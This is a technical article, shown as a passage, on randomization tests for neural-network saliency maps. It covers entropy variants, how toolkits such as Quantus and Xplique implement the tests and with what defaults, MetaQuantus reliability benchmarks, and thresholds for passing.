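Keeping the signs also has little effect on the entropy for normal noise. It prevents a score of −5 from being counted together with a score of 5, but taking absolute values first would change the entropy only from 3.89 to about 3.85 nats. Taking absolute values halves the range and therefore the bin width, which nearly makes up for merging positive and negative scores.

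The usual alternative, which Klotz and colleagues use as a separate measure of complexity, divides each pixel's absolute score by the sum of all absolute scores and takes the entropy of the resulting shares. This entropy is highest when every pixel contributes equally. For a map of 224 × 224 pixels, the maximum is ln 50,176, or about 10.8 nats. The two entropies measure different things, as some simple maps of that size show.

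| Map | Histogram entropy, 100 bins (nats) | Entropy of shares (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel scores 1, the rest 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Half the pixels score 1, half 0 | 0.7 | 10.1 |
| Every pixel scores 1 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| Normal noise | 3.9 | 10.5 |
| Normal noise with one extreme pixel | 2.8 | 10.5 |
| Uniform noise between 0 and 1 | 4.6 | 10.6 |

Histogram entropy measures how varied the scores are. It is low, and practically the same, for a map that concentrates everything on one pixel and a map that treats all pixels alike. Wickstrøm and colleagues explain the test by saying that a trained network's maps should be more focused and so have lower entropy, but that reasoning fits the entropy of shares better.

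The entropy of shares is also much less sensitive to an extreme pixel and to the type of noise. But it suits this test less well in one respect, because many different maps are already close to its maximum. If half the pixels score 1 and the map then turns into normal noise, the entropy of shares rises only from 10.1 to 10.5 nats, a score of 0.04, while histogram entropy would rise from 0.7 to 3.9 nats. The shares also use absolute values, so they lose the signs.

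Klotz and colleagues also describe a measure of sparseness based on the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is high when a few pixels hold most of the total score. A concentrated map isn't always better, as they show with an image that is almost entirely forest. Occlusion, a method that slides a patch over the image and records how the prediction changes, produced a map that highlighted the forest evenly and had a sparseness of 0.08. An LRP map concentrated on a small area and had a sparseness of 0.47. They consider the Occlusion map easy to interpret and the LRP map misleading.

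This criticism applies less directly to the efficient test, which scores the change in complexity instead of complexity itself. But the test divides by the starting entropy, so a map that correctly spreads varied attributions over a whole forest has a lower maximum score than one that highlights a small patch. Replacing histogram entropy with either of the other measures wouldn't make the test sensitive to location, because shuffling the pixels leaves all three unchanged.

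## Implementations in evaluation toolkits

The number of bins is one of many settings that affect a randomization score. Researchers who run a test through a toolkit use its defaults for every setting they don't choose themselves. Two studies can therefore report different scores for the same test on the same network.

The Python library Quantus contains the original, smoothed and efficient tests. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) presented it as a general toolkit for evaluating explanations of neural networks, and four of these eight authors also wrote the 2024 paper on the revised tests. Xplique, a library for TensorFlow, has its own version of the original test. Some other toolkits contain only parts of the tests or none.

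### What a toolkit standardizes

A toolkit first wraps the network in an object with standard functions, so that the same test code works on any network. In Quantus, one of these functions supplies copies of the network, each with one more randomized layer than the last. The function makes the copies one at a time, because holding a copy for every layer in memory caused crashes with bigger networks.

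An explanation function computes the saliency maps, a similarity or complexity function turns them into scores, and an aggregation step may average the scores. Quantus keeps its explanation, normalization and similarity functions in separate modules, so a user can replace one without changing the others.

The user still decides what the map contains. According to Quantus' *Getting Started*, users can supply their own explanation function if it returns an array whose shape matches the input, and should "flatten channels if necessary". A colour image has three gradient values per pixel, which users can combine in several ways.

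The example in the library's README, reproduced in *quantus* on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, computes Saliency by summing the absolute gradients over the channels. The sum has no effect in the example because its black-and-white digits have only one channel. But on colour images it differs from the method of Simonyan and colleagues, who took the largest absolute gradient across the channels. For instance, a pixel with gradients of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1 ranks above one with 0.6, 0 and 0 by the sum (1.0 against 0.6) but below it by the maximum (0.5 against 0.6).

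Quantus also accepts maps that the user computed beforehand, but a randomization test still needs an explanation function to compute new maps for the randomized networks. If the saved maps contain absolute values and the function keeps the signs, the test compares two different kinds of map. For scores distributed symmetrically around zero, the expected correlation between a map and its absolute values is zero, so a method that ignored the weights completely would look perfectly sensitive to them. Users can catch this mistake by running the comparison once before randomizing, when a deterministic method should get a similarity of exactly 1.

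#### Class scores or probabilities

Most classifiers use a final function called softmax to turn class scores into probabilities, and a saliency map can explain either. In Xplique's *API*, the developers usually recommend explaining the class score, because a map of the probability explains "why this class rather than another". The Quantus wrapper also leaves softmax off by default, and it can remove a softmax layer from the end of a network.

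The map of a class score and the map of its probability can differ a lot. With two classes, the gradient of the cat probability p is p(1 − p) times the difference between the gradients of the cat and dog scores. If the cat score has the gradient (3, 1) and the dog score has (3, −1), the map of the cat score gives most weight to the first pixel, but the map of the probability is proportional to (0, 2) and gives that pixel no weight. A test can only compare maps of the output that the explanation function used.

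### The three tests in Quantus

In Quantus, the classes for the revised tests are SmoothMPRT and EfficientMPRT. The README lists the original test as MPRT, but the stored output of the *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* still has the older name, Model Parameter Randomisation. Anyone searching published code for the test should look for both names.

According to the README in Ecosyste.ms, the original test randomizes layers cumulatively or one at a time. The README describes SmoothMPRT as comparing averaged maps from the trained network and the fully random one, but in their 2024 paper, Hedström and colleagues compared the averages after randomizing each layer. A "smoothed score" could therefore be a single end point or a summary of a curve. The README's "discrete entropy" for EfficientMPRT is the histogram entropy described in the previous section.

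Quantus also has a Random Logit Test, which automates Sixt and colleagues' comparison of maps for different classes and so complements bottom-up randomization.

The README warns that the metrics' creators have not verified the library's implementations. This matters more for the original test, which comes from a different group, than for the two variants, because Hedström helped write both their paper and the library's code.

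#### Order, seed and defaults

The function that supplies random networks in Quantus uses the top-down order and a seed of 42 by default. The other orders are "bottom_up" and "independent", which randomizes one layer at a time. Calling the function directly without choosing an order therefore gives the 2018 procedure, not the bottom-up one that Hedström and colleagues used in their revision. A test class can pass its own order and seed, so a test may not use these defaults.

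In an independent run, unlike a cumulative one, the last network has only one random layer, so reporting its score as "after randomization" would be misleading.

Defaults differ between metrics in the same library. Two of Quantus' faithfulness metrics, Faithfulness Correlation and Region Perturbation, keep the signs of the scores and normalize the maps by default. But Quantus averages the results over all inputs for Faithfulness Correlation, while for Region Perturbation it returns one result per input. A user therefore can't infer the defaults of a randomization test from those of another metric.

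The Quantus online reference page for the original test lists no parameters. Python can print the arguments of the installed class, but these may not reveal every setting. In both faithfulness metrics, for example, normalization is on but the default normalization function is "None", so code inside the class chooses the function. It is safest to set the order, seed, similarity function, normalization and treatment of signs explicitly, and to check the constructor's source code for any other settings.

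#### What counts as a layer

The wrapper counts a network's "randomisable" layers, but its documentation doesn't define the term, and the Quantus reference page for the PyTorch version is blank. The definition can change the curve considerably. ResNet-18 is named for its 18 layers with weights, but the standard PyTorch version also has three convolutional layers in its skip connections and 20 batch-normalization layers. A cumulative test could have 18 stages, 21 if it includes the skip-connection layers, or 41 if it also includes batch normalization. An average over the stages would weight the parts of the network differently in each case.

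Batch normalization layers raise a second problem because they have a learned scale and shift and also store the mean and variance of their inputs from training. If a toolkit redraws only the convolutional and fully connected weights, the "fully random" network keeps all of these values. If the toolkit resets them to their starting values, typically a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the layers no longer normalize their inputs, and activations may grow or shrink from layer to layer. Both choices are defensible, but they produce different random networks and possibly different maps. The standard VGG-16 has no batch normalization, so this choice could affect a comparison between the two architectures.

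A fixed seed makes a run repeatable with the same software, but it gives only one sample of random weights. The same seed also produces different networks in PyTorch and TensorFlow, because the two frameworks generate random numbers differently and may draw the weights from different distributions.

### Changes between versions of Quantus

Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus* reproduces the release notes from GitHub. Several releases contain changes that could alter the result of a randomization test.

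| Version | Change | Possible effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2.0 | Unexpected arguments cause an error | A misspelt setting no longer goes unnoticed |
| 0.3.0 | The default normalization divides by the maximum | SSIM and squared error can change |
| 0.3.2 | Second-moment normalization becomes available | None unless the user or the test selects it |
| 0.4.4 | Fixes to softmax in the PyTorch wrapper | Maps may explain a different output |
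| 0.5.0 | SmoothMPRT and EfficientMPRT become available | None for existing tests |
| 0.5.1 | Bug fixes to EfficientMPRT | Efficient scores may differ from those of 0.5.0 |
| 0.5.2 | Fix to an indentation bug in the metrics | Unclear, as the notes don't name a metric |
| 0.5.3 | Explanation arguments added to SmoothMPRT | Smoothed scores may come from different maps |
| 0.6.0 | Correlation functions adapted to work on batches, and a fix to normalization arguments | Probably small for correlations, unclear for normalization |

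The developers changed the default normalization in version 0.3.0 because the old function treated positive and negative scores differently. For a map with the scores 4, 2 and −1, dividing by the largest absolute score gives 1, 0.5 and −0.25. Scaling positive and negative scores separately, each by their largest absolute value, gives 1, 0.5 and −1, so the weak negative score becomes as strong as the highest positive one. Both methods keep the order of the signed scores, so their rank correlation with another map wouldn't change. However, SSIM would change, as would a rank correlation of absolute values taken after normalization.

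The explanation arguments added in version 0.5.3 carry settings such as the name of the attribution method. If a test doesn't pass them on, the explanation function uses its own defaults, and a user might ask for Integrated Gradients but get a score for a different method. The release notes list the addition as a bug fix, so smoothed scores from versions 0.5.0 to 0.5.2 need checking, especially if the user chose the method through these arguments.

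An indentation bug can be just as hard to notice. Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong to a loop or a condition, so a misplaced line may run too often or not at all without causing an error.

For version 0.6.0, the developers compared the old and new outputs over 30 random runs per sample. For metrics with a random component, the outputs agreed strongly in more than 90% of cases. None of the five metrics they list as converted to batch processing is a randomization test, but a randomization test may use the adapted rank correlation. Version 0.6.0 is the latest release in the notes and dates from about July 2025. Ecosyste.ms records the last change to the repository on 21 July 2025.

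The README for the 2024 paper's code lists Quantus 0.5.0 or later as a requirement, but the requirements file installs exactly 0.5.0. Anyone who installs from that file runs the efficient test without the fixes made in 0.5.1. The published results may still be free of the bug, because Hedström and colleagues may have used a development version of their own library. Rerunning the experiments with both 0.5.0 and a later version would show whether the scores change.

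MetaQuantus, a library for testing evaluation measures, instead has an open-ended requirement of Quantus 0.3.2 or later, according to its README in Ecosyste.ms. That range includes every change in the lower part of the table, so two people who follow the same instructions a year apart may run different code. The package page, Quantus' *A toolkit to evaluate neural network explanations*, tells users to "carefully note the Quantus release version" for this reason.

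### Xplique's version of the original test

Xplique's `ModelRandomizationMetric` class computes the Spearman correlation between the maps before and after randomization, averaged over all inputs. Lower scores are better. It works on a copy of the network and uses a default seed of 42. It covers neither of the revised tests because it has no settings for averaging maps over noisy inputs or measuring entropy. A user could approximate the smoothed test for the Gradient method by giving the metric a SmoothGrad explainer, provided the explainer keeps the signs.

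By default, the metric randomizes only the top 25% of layers (those nearest the output) and makes a single comparison instead of producing a curve. The remaining layers keep their trained weights, so Binder and colleagues' objections to top-down randomization apply. The default is good at detecting methods that ignore the upper layers, but a method that depended only on the last layer would get an excellent score.

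Even "25%" is ambiguous, because Xplique doesn't define which layers count. VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights, so a quarter is the last four, which are one convolutional layer and three fully connected layers. But the version in Keras, TensorFlow's interface for building networks, has 23 layers because it also counts the input, the pooling layers and a flattening layer. A quarter of that is 5.75. If Xplique rounds down to five, it randomizes the three fully connected layers but no convolutional layers, because the other two of the five have no weights.

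Users can instead specify a different fraction, a number of layers or the name of a layer at which to stop. Setting "reverse" to false makes the randomization run from the input upward. The documentation's example of this order stops after three layers, so choosing the order alone does not produce a full bottom-up cascade.

Like other metrics in the library, this one accepts an activation, such as softmax, but the documentation describes it as "not used directly". Changing this argument may therefore have no effect, so a user who wants to test maps of probabilities should apply the activation in the model or the explainer.

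### Toolkits with parts of the tests

Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, implements the averaging step of the smoothed test in its NoiseTunnel tool. NoiseTunnel does not randomize the network or compare maps, so the user has to write those steps. The smoothed test uses the same noisy copies before and after randomization, but NoiseTunnel draws new noise each time it runs, so the user has to reset the random seed before each call. Besides the ordinary mean, NoiseTunnel can return the variance of the scores or the mean of their squares. Neither removes noise as the test requires, because the variance measures the fluctuation itself, and positive and negative noise can't cancel in a mean of squares.

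PnPXAI has a Complexity metric that computes the histogram entropy of one map. To run the efficient test, the user would have to add the randomization and the comparison. The metric converts maps with several colour channels to greyscale before sorting the scores into bins, which can change the entropy.

PnPXAI and Quantus both have a metric called Complexity, but they calculate it differently. PnPXAI cites a 2020 paper by Bhatt, Weller and Moura for its metric, and Quantus credits Bhatt and colleagues. Quantus uses the entropy of shares from the previous section, which can give a very different value from PnPXAI's metric for the same map. Someone who builds an efficient test from a toolkit's "complexity" function could easily pick the wrong entropy.

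BEExAI, a benchmark library for tabular data, offers none of the three tests. Its metrics cover complexity, faithfulness and robustness to small changes in the input. Its complexity metric also uses the entropy of shares but rescales it to between 0 and 1, so its values differ from those of Quantus.

### One test name, several scores

DFKI's catalogue of evaluation metrics leaves both the randomization order and the similarity measure open, allowing "any suitable similarity metric". An invented example shows how much scores for the same named metric can differ. Suppose a network has four layers and a method produces five-pixel maps. The signed rank correlation with the original map changes as follows.

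| Order | 1 random layer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Bottom-up | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The original map is (5, −4, 3, −2, 1), and the fully random network's map is (5, 4, −3, 2, 1). Three values have changed sign, so the signed rank correlation is 0. The absolute values are the same in both maps, so their correlation is 1. A study of this method could report either result, depending on the settings.

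| Settings | Reported score |
|---|---|
| Top 25% of layers, signed | 0.80 |
| Top-down, mean of the four stages, signed | 0.38 |
| The same, including the comparison before randomization | 0.50 |
| Bottom-up, mean of the four stages, signed | 0.05 |
| Full randomization only, signed | 0.00 |
| Full randomization only, absolute values | 1.00 |

The values 0.80 and 0.05 both describe the same method on the same network. If separate papers reported them, a reader might wrongly conclude that the method with 0.05 was far more sensitive to the weights.

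Scores from the efficient test are also easy to misread. With 100 bins, each of the five pixels falls into its own bin before and after randomization, so the entropy doesn't change and the score is 0. This is a poor result for the efficient test, although 0 is the desired result for a signed rank correlation.

Readers can compare scores across studies only if they know the settings behind them. At a minimum, a study should report the following.

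| Setting | What to report |
|---|---|
| Software | Toolkit, framework and exact versions |
| Attribution method | All its settings, and how it combines colour channels |
| Explained output | Class score or probability, and predicted or true class |
| Randomized layers | Order, stopping point and definition of a layer |
| New weights | Distribution, treatment of batch normalization, seeds and number of random networks |
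| Preparation of maps | Normalization, absolute values and the order of these steps |
| Comparison | Similarity measure and its constants, or type of entropy and number of bins |
| Added noise | Number of copies, standard deviation on the scale of the preprocessed input, and whether both networks receive the same copies |
| Final score | End point, mean or area, averaging over inputs, treatment of undefined values and which direction is better |

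## How reliable the revised tests are

Even with fixed settings, a test may give unstable scores. Researchers have no correct maps to check the scores against, but they can check whether the scores stay the same after trivial changes and shift after destructive ones. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) developed a procedure for this kind of check, called meta-evaluation, in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* and released it as the MetaQuantus library. The 2024 paper on the smoothed and efficient tests used MetaQuantus to compare them with the original test.

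### How MetaQuantus works

MetaQuantus adds noise to the input images or the network's weights. A perturbation is small if the network still predicts the same class, and disruptive if the prediction changes. For images, the suggested settings add a random number to each pixel, between −0.001 and 0.001 for a small perturbation and between 0 and 1 for a disruptive one. For weights, MetaQuantus multiplies each weight by a random number with a mean of 1. This number varies very little for a small perturbation and a lot for a disruptive one.

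The procedure runs as follows.

1. Apply the evaluation test to several attribution methods and record a score for each method on each image.
2. Make a small perturbation, recompute the maps and run the test again. Repeat this K times with new noise.
3. Do the same with disruptive perturbations.
4. Calculate four components, each between 0 and 1, and average them.

Two of the components compare the distributions of scores before and after the perturbation using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks for a shift between paired measurements. Its p-value is high when there is little sign of a shift. After small perturbations the component is the average p-value, and after disruptive ones it is 1 minus the average p-value.

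The other two components of MetaQuantus are the share of methods that keep their rank after small perturbations and the share whose scores get worse after disruptive ones. Suppose a test gives methods A, B and C scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 on an image, where higher is better. If a small perturbation changes the scores to 0.70, 0.72 and 0.30, A and B swap places and only C keeps its rank, so the first share is one third. If a disruptive perturbation changes the original scores to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, the scores of A and B get worse, so the second share is two thirds.

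The meta-consistency score is the average of the four components. MetaQuantus calculates it separately for perturbed inputs and perturbed weights, then averages the two results. The table shows Hedström and colleagues' 2023 results for the original test, obtained with a ResNet-18, ImageNet photographs and three attribution methods.

| Component | Inputs perturbed | Weights perturbed |
|---|---|---|
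| Small perturbation: average p-value | 0.454 | 0.465 |
| Disruptive perturbation: 1 minus average p-value | 0.909 | 0.563 |
| Small perturbation: share of ranks unchanged | 0.967 | 0.954 |
| Disruptive perturbation: share of scores that got worse | 0.720 | 0.541 |
| Meta-consistency | 0.762 | 0.631 |

The overall score was 0.697. The original test ranked the three methods very consistently under small perturbations, but only about half its scores got worse when the weights were badly disrupted.

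### What counts as a good score?

Meta-consistency runs from 0 to 1, but a useless test can score 0.5. Hedström and colleagues showed this with a dummy test that always returned the same set of scores, whatever the network, image or map. It scored the maximum on both components for small perturbations and zero on both for disruptive ones.

They also built a dummy test from random numbers, which scored only about 0.31. But they drew the post-perturbation numbers from a higher range, so the dummy test's scores never got worse. If all the numbers came from the same distribution, three of the components would average 0.5 and the fourth, the share of unchanged ranks, would average one divided by the number of methods. So the expected meta-consistency would be 0.5 with two methods and 0.425 with five.

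Most tests also cannot reach a meta-consistency of 1. If small perturbations make the scores fluctuate without shifting them in either direction, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. The values of 0.454 and 0.465 in the table are therefore close to what harmless fluctuation would produce. With an average of 0.5, meta-consistency would be only 0.875 even if the other three components were perfect.

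The p-values also depend on the number of images. Suppose a small perturbation shifts the scores by a tenth of the standard deviation of the differences. A typical p-value would be about 0.5 with 50 images but about 0.002 with 1,000. The 2023 experiments used 1,024 images on MNIST and 206 on ImageNet, the latter in batches of 50. This may help explain why the original test's average p-values after small perturbations were only about 0.26 on MNIST. Scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare.

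### The 2024 benchmark

Hedström and colleagues compared the three randomization tests on the four pairs of networks and datasets from their entropy experiments, two with LeNet and two with ImageNet. They used five perturbations and three iterations.

For each pair, they used four randomly chosen groups of attribution methods:

- **Two methods:** GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients
- **Three methods:** Saliency, LRP-z+ and Input × Gradient
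- **Four methods:** Gradient, GradCAM, LRP-epsilon and Guided Backpropagation
- **Five methods:** Guided Backpropagation, GradientSHAP, GradCAM, LRP-epsilon and Saliency

This makes 16 settings. The table gives the meta-consistency scores for seven of them, with standard deviations.

| Network and dataset | Methods | Efficient | Smoothed | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 3 | 0.740 ± 0.036 | 0.580 ± 0.006 | 0.600 ± 0.048 |
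| LeNet, MNIST | 5 | 0.618 ± 0.012 | 0.623 ± 0.004 | 0.597 ± 0.012 |
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 0.625 ± 0.002 | 0.613 ± 0.119 | 0.594 ± 0.088 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 3 | 0.709 ± 0.047 | 0.658 ± 0.054 | 0.691 ± 0.045 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 4 | 0.646 ± 0.052 | 0.678 ± 0.050 | 0.673 ± 0.057 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2 | 0.548 ± 0.032 | 0.533 ± 0.060 | 0.523 ± 0.043 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 4 | 0.630 ± 0.041 | 0.688 ± 0.052 | 0.637 ± 0.053 |

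The following summary, calculated from all 16 settings, shows a modest advantage for the revised tests.

| | Efficient | Smoothed | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings with the highest score | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Settings below the original test | 4 | 4 | – |
| Mean of all 16 settings | 0.647 | 0.624 | 0.611 |
| Mean of the 8 LeNet settings | 0.668 | 0.614 | 0.600 |
| Mean of the 8 ImageNet settings | 0.625 | 0.635 | 0.623 |
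| Mean without the three-method group | 0.627 | 0.624 | 0.599 |

Hedström and colleagues conclude that the changes made the test more reliable, but note that not all the differences are statistically significant. The original test never came first, which is some evidence for their conclusion, and each revised test beat it in 12 of the 16 settings. If every comparison were a coin toss, a given revised test would win at least 12 about 4% of the time. But the settings share networks, images and attribution methods, so they are not independent, and the true probability could be considerably higher.

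Most of the individual differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. The winner beats the runner-up by more than either test's standard deviation in only three settings, all of them wins for the efficient test with LeNet on images of digits or clothing. On ImageNet, the efficient test's mean is only 0.002 above the original's. Someone who works with photographs therefore has little reason to prefer the efficient test for its reliability, although it needs much less computation than a full layer-by-layer test.

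Some of the scores are close to 0.5, the score expected from random numbers. With VGG-16 and the two-method group, the original test scored 0.523 and the efficient test 0.548. The two methods, GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients, are closely related, so it may be hard for any test to rank them consistently.

#### The choice of attribution methods

The efficient test's lead over the smoothed test comes almost entirely from the three-method group. Without that group, the efficient test averages 0.627 and the smoothed test 0.624. In the three-method group, the smoothed test does worse than the original on all four pairs of networks and datasets, but it beats the original in all 12 other settings, often narrowly.

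The reason is unclear. LRP-z+ or Input × Gradient may be responsible, since they appear only in the three-method group. Saliency seems less likely to be the cause, because it is also in the five-method group, where the smoothed test beats the original every time. It does take absolute values, though, which prevents noise from cancelling when the smoothed test averages the maps.

In 2023, Hedström and colleagues tested several sets of two to four methods and concluded that the choice of set had little influence on meta-consistency. The 2024 paper relies on that finding, but its own results don't fit it well. With ResNet-18, the efficient test scores 0.577 for the two-method group and 0.709 for the three-method group. That 0.13 gap is several times larger than the differences between the tests' overall means, so the two revised tests could easily rank in a different order if other groups were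 used.

#### Comparing only the end points

The benchmark provides no evidence about layer order. MetaQuantus needs a single score for each image, so Hedström and colleagues scored the original and smoothed tests only after randomizing all the layers, when both orders give the same result. They also report using a correlation coefficient instead of SSIM for these scores.

The comparison is narrower than the names of the tests suggest. The original and smoothed tests differ only in whether they average the maps over noisy inputs, so the gap of 0.013 between their means estimates the effect of averaging alone. The efficient test compares the same two networks but uses entropy instead of correlation.

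They expected that using only the end point would improve the original test's results. If so, the benchmark would understate the revised tests' advantage over the layer-by-layer procedure. However, the 2023 version averaged the correlation over the layers and scored 0.697 with ResNet-18, while the highest of the four end-point scores for that network is 0.691. These scores show no sign of the expected improvement, but they don't settle the question because the experiments used different groups of methods.

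#### Should a disrupted network score worse?

One of the four components may favour the efficient test for a reason unrelated to reliability. Under MetaQuantus, an evaluation test should give worse scores after a disruptive perturbation. This requirement makes sense for many evaluation measures but is doubtful for the original randomization test.

For a linear function with weights (3, −1), the Gradient method produces the map (3, −1). Randomizing the weights to (1, 2) changes the map to (1, 2), so Gradient passes. If a disruptive perturbation had first changed the weights to (−2, 4), randomizing them to (1, 2) would still change the map, and Gradient should pass again. The method depends on the weights whether or not they are good, so a test of that dependence should not give it a worse score after the perturbation.

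The 2023 results fit this argument. After disruptive changes to the weights, the share of the original test's scores that got worse was 0.541 on ImageNet, 0.463 on MNIST, 0.414 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.344 on MNIST digits pasted onto photographs. These values are close to or below the 0.5 that chance would produce. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that this component won't approach 1 in practice, because they derived it from an idealized evaluation measure. They attribute the shortfall to variation in the scores rather than to any special feature of randomization tests.

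There is better reason to expect the efficient test to respond when the network is disrupted. If the disruption already makes the network's map more disordered, full randomization can't increase the entropy as much, and the score falls. This could account for part of the test's lead. The 2024 paper plots the four components but gives numbers only for their average, so it is hard to tell how much of the lead this explains.

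### A consistent test can still be wrong

Meta-consistency measures whether a test behaves consistently, not whether it measures the right thing. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that reliability "does not necessarily imply any intrinsic validity".

A hypothetical test shows how much the two can differ. Suppose it ignores the saliency map and returns the network's confidence in the class it originally predicted. A disruptive perturbation makes the network predict another class, so its confidence in the original class will usually fall, and both components for disruptive perturbations would be close to 1. Every attribution method gets the same score, so the ranks never change if ties keep their order. If small perturbations raise the confidence as often as they lower it, the average p-value is about 0.5.

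This test would have a meta-consistency of about 0.875, well above 0.740, the highest score in the 2024 benchmark, even though it gives no information about any attribution method. Even if small perturbations shifted the confidence consistently in one direction, the score would still be about 0.75.

A high meta-consistency score doesn't resolve the objections to histogram entropy, because a test can be perfectly consistent even if it doesn't account for where the attribution scores are in the image.

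Another reason for caution is that three of the 2024 paper's four authors also wrote the MetaQuantus paper. MetaQuantus came first, so they are unlikely to have designed it around the revised tests, but the same assumptions about what makes a good test may have shaped both.

### Results from other groups

Klotz and colleagues, who had no part in developing MetaQuantus, used it in 2025 to compare ten evaluation measures on three sets of satellite images. They used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 classifiers, 512 images and five attribution methods: Occlusion, LIME, GradCAM, LRP and DeepLIFT. As in the 2024 benchmark, they used five perturbations and three iterations.

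The efficient test had a mean meta-consistency of 0.68, level with one measure of robustness to small input changes. Only another such robustness measure scored higher, at 0.79. The Random Logit Test, which compares maps for different classes, scored 0.60. The result was similar on all three datasets. This is good evidence that the efficient test's consistency is not limited to the images and methods its developers chose. But Klotz and colleagues did not include the original or smoothed test, so the result doesn't show that the efficient test improves on either.

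Their lowest score, 0.51, went to a measure that checks whether the highest-scoring pixels lie within the area of the target class. When one kind of land cover fills the whole image, any map gets a perfect result, so the measure behaves much like the dummy test with constant scores, which scored 0.5.

The study also shows how much a measure's settings can affect its meta-consistency. IROF, which removes parts of the image and tracks the prediction, scored between 0.58 and 0.75, depending on the order of removal and what replaced the missing parts. That range is far wider than the gap between the three randomization tests' means in the 2024 benchmark. The efficient test's number of bins and the smoothed test's noise level might have similar effects, but the benchmark reports only one configuration of each test.

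On the efficient test, LIME did no better than the random baseline of Klotz and colleagues, and the baseline also beat LRP and Occlusion on one dataset each. In all, the real methods did no better than the baseline in 5 of 15 comparisons. So the efficient test can have one of the highest meta-consistency scores in a study and still fail to separate some real methods from random numbers. On the Random Logit Test, the baseline beat every method on every dataset.

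#### Do different tests agree?

Another way to study evaluation measures is to check whether they rank attribution methods alike. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared 14 measures, including the original test with top-down randomization but neither of the revised tests. They applied the measures to nine attribution methods and three dummy maps: random numbers, the output of an edge detector and a fixed bright spot in the centre of the image. They used 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR10, a set of small photographs.

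Stassin and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Between the original test and the Random Logit Test, τ was 0.76 on ImageNet with both ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 0.53 on CIFAR10. When 12 maps are ranked, a τ of 0.76 means that the two tests order about 8 of the 66 pairs differently. Stassin and colleagues treat measures as potentially redundant only if τ is above 0.9, so they consider the two tests related but not interchangeable. They found no significant correlation between randomization tests and measures of other properties, such as faithfulness or complexity.

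The dummy maps probably make the agreement look stronger than it is. Both tests gave poor scores to the edge detector and the bright spot, whose maps never change, and tended to rank the random map too highly. If both put the random map first and the two fixed maps last, all 8 disagreements are among the 36 pairs of real methods, and τ for those methods alone would be only about 0.56.

Some of the remaining agreement may come from noise, which can improve a method's result in both tests. Repeating the comparison with the smoothed test and without the dummy maps would show how much agreement is left after averaging removes some of the noise.

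## Do the revised tests change the verdicts on attribution methods?

Guided Backpropagation failed the original test in 2018. In 2024, Hedström and colleagues concluded that it passes, along with the other nine methods they tested, and their efficient test ranked it above Gradient. The verdict changed mostly because the standard for passing was lower, while the ranking changed because of the test itself. There is little outside evidence that the new ranking is better.

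### Which methods pass?

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) required a method's maps to "differ substantially" after randomization. They set no numerical threshold and judged from the maps and the similarity curves. Hedström and colleagues (2024) passed all ten methods because each showed "some degree of change", which is a much easier standard to meet. For example, a method whose maps kept a similarity of 0.95 to the originals after full randomization would meet this standard but surely fail the 2018 one.

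The two verdicts also concern different parts of the network. Once the bug in the 2018 code is corrected, both can be right, because Guided Backpropagation depends on the network's weights but hardly on those in the upper layers. The 2018 rejection therefore still holds for anyone who wants to know why a network chose one class over another.

"Some degree of change" is a low standard, since even a random attribution meets it. A simple control is to compute the map twice with the same weights. A deterministic method gives the same map both times, but a random attribution gives different maps, so a change in its map after the weights are randomized isn't evidence that it depends on the network.

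DFKI's catalogue describes a stricter control, which Kindermans and colleagues proposed in 2019. It adds a constant to the input and adjusts the first layer's biases so that the network's computations and outputs stay the same. The map should then stay the same. For example, f(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ gives 29 for the input (10, 1). If we add 1 to both inputs and subtract 2 from the output, the result is still 29. The Gradient map stays at (3, −1), but the Input × Gradient map changes from (30, −1) to (33, −2). A random attribution would fail this control, but so does Input × Gradient.

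#### Thresholds in later studies

There is no agreed threshold for passing the tests, and many studies judge the maps only by eye. Two examples use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomizes the attention layers of a small transformer from the top block down and reports that the maps "are destroyed". *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports that maps from the Grad-ECLIP method "change visibly". Noise could make the maps look just as different, so neither result shows how much of the change reflects learned weights.

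A study of glaucoma diagnosis, *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, compares maps numerically instead. It reduces each map to seven values, one per sector of the image, and correlates the values from trained and randomized networks over 148 images. The correlations reached at most about 0.25 in absolute value, so the study kept all its methods, though it doesn't explain why 0.25 is low enough. Summarizing whole sectors probably removes some pixel noise, which makes these low correlations more convincing than the same numbers would be for single pixels.

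*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* has a better solution because it derives its reference points from the data. The study tests three convolutional networks and three transformers, with 25 trained versions of the final layer (the "head"). The upper reference point, or ceiling, is the agreement between maps from two halves of the set of heads. The lower one, or floor, is the agreement between maps of two different images of the same class. An attribution method fails if its correlation stays near the ceiling after randomization.

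An invented example shows why the reference points matter. Suppose two methods both have a correlation of 0.5 after randomization.

| | Floor | Ceiling | Correlation after randomization | Position between floor and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 20% |
| Method B | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 90% |

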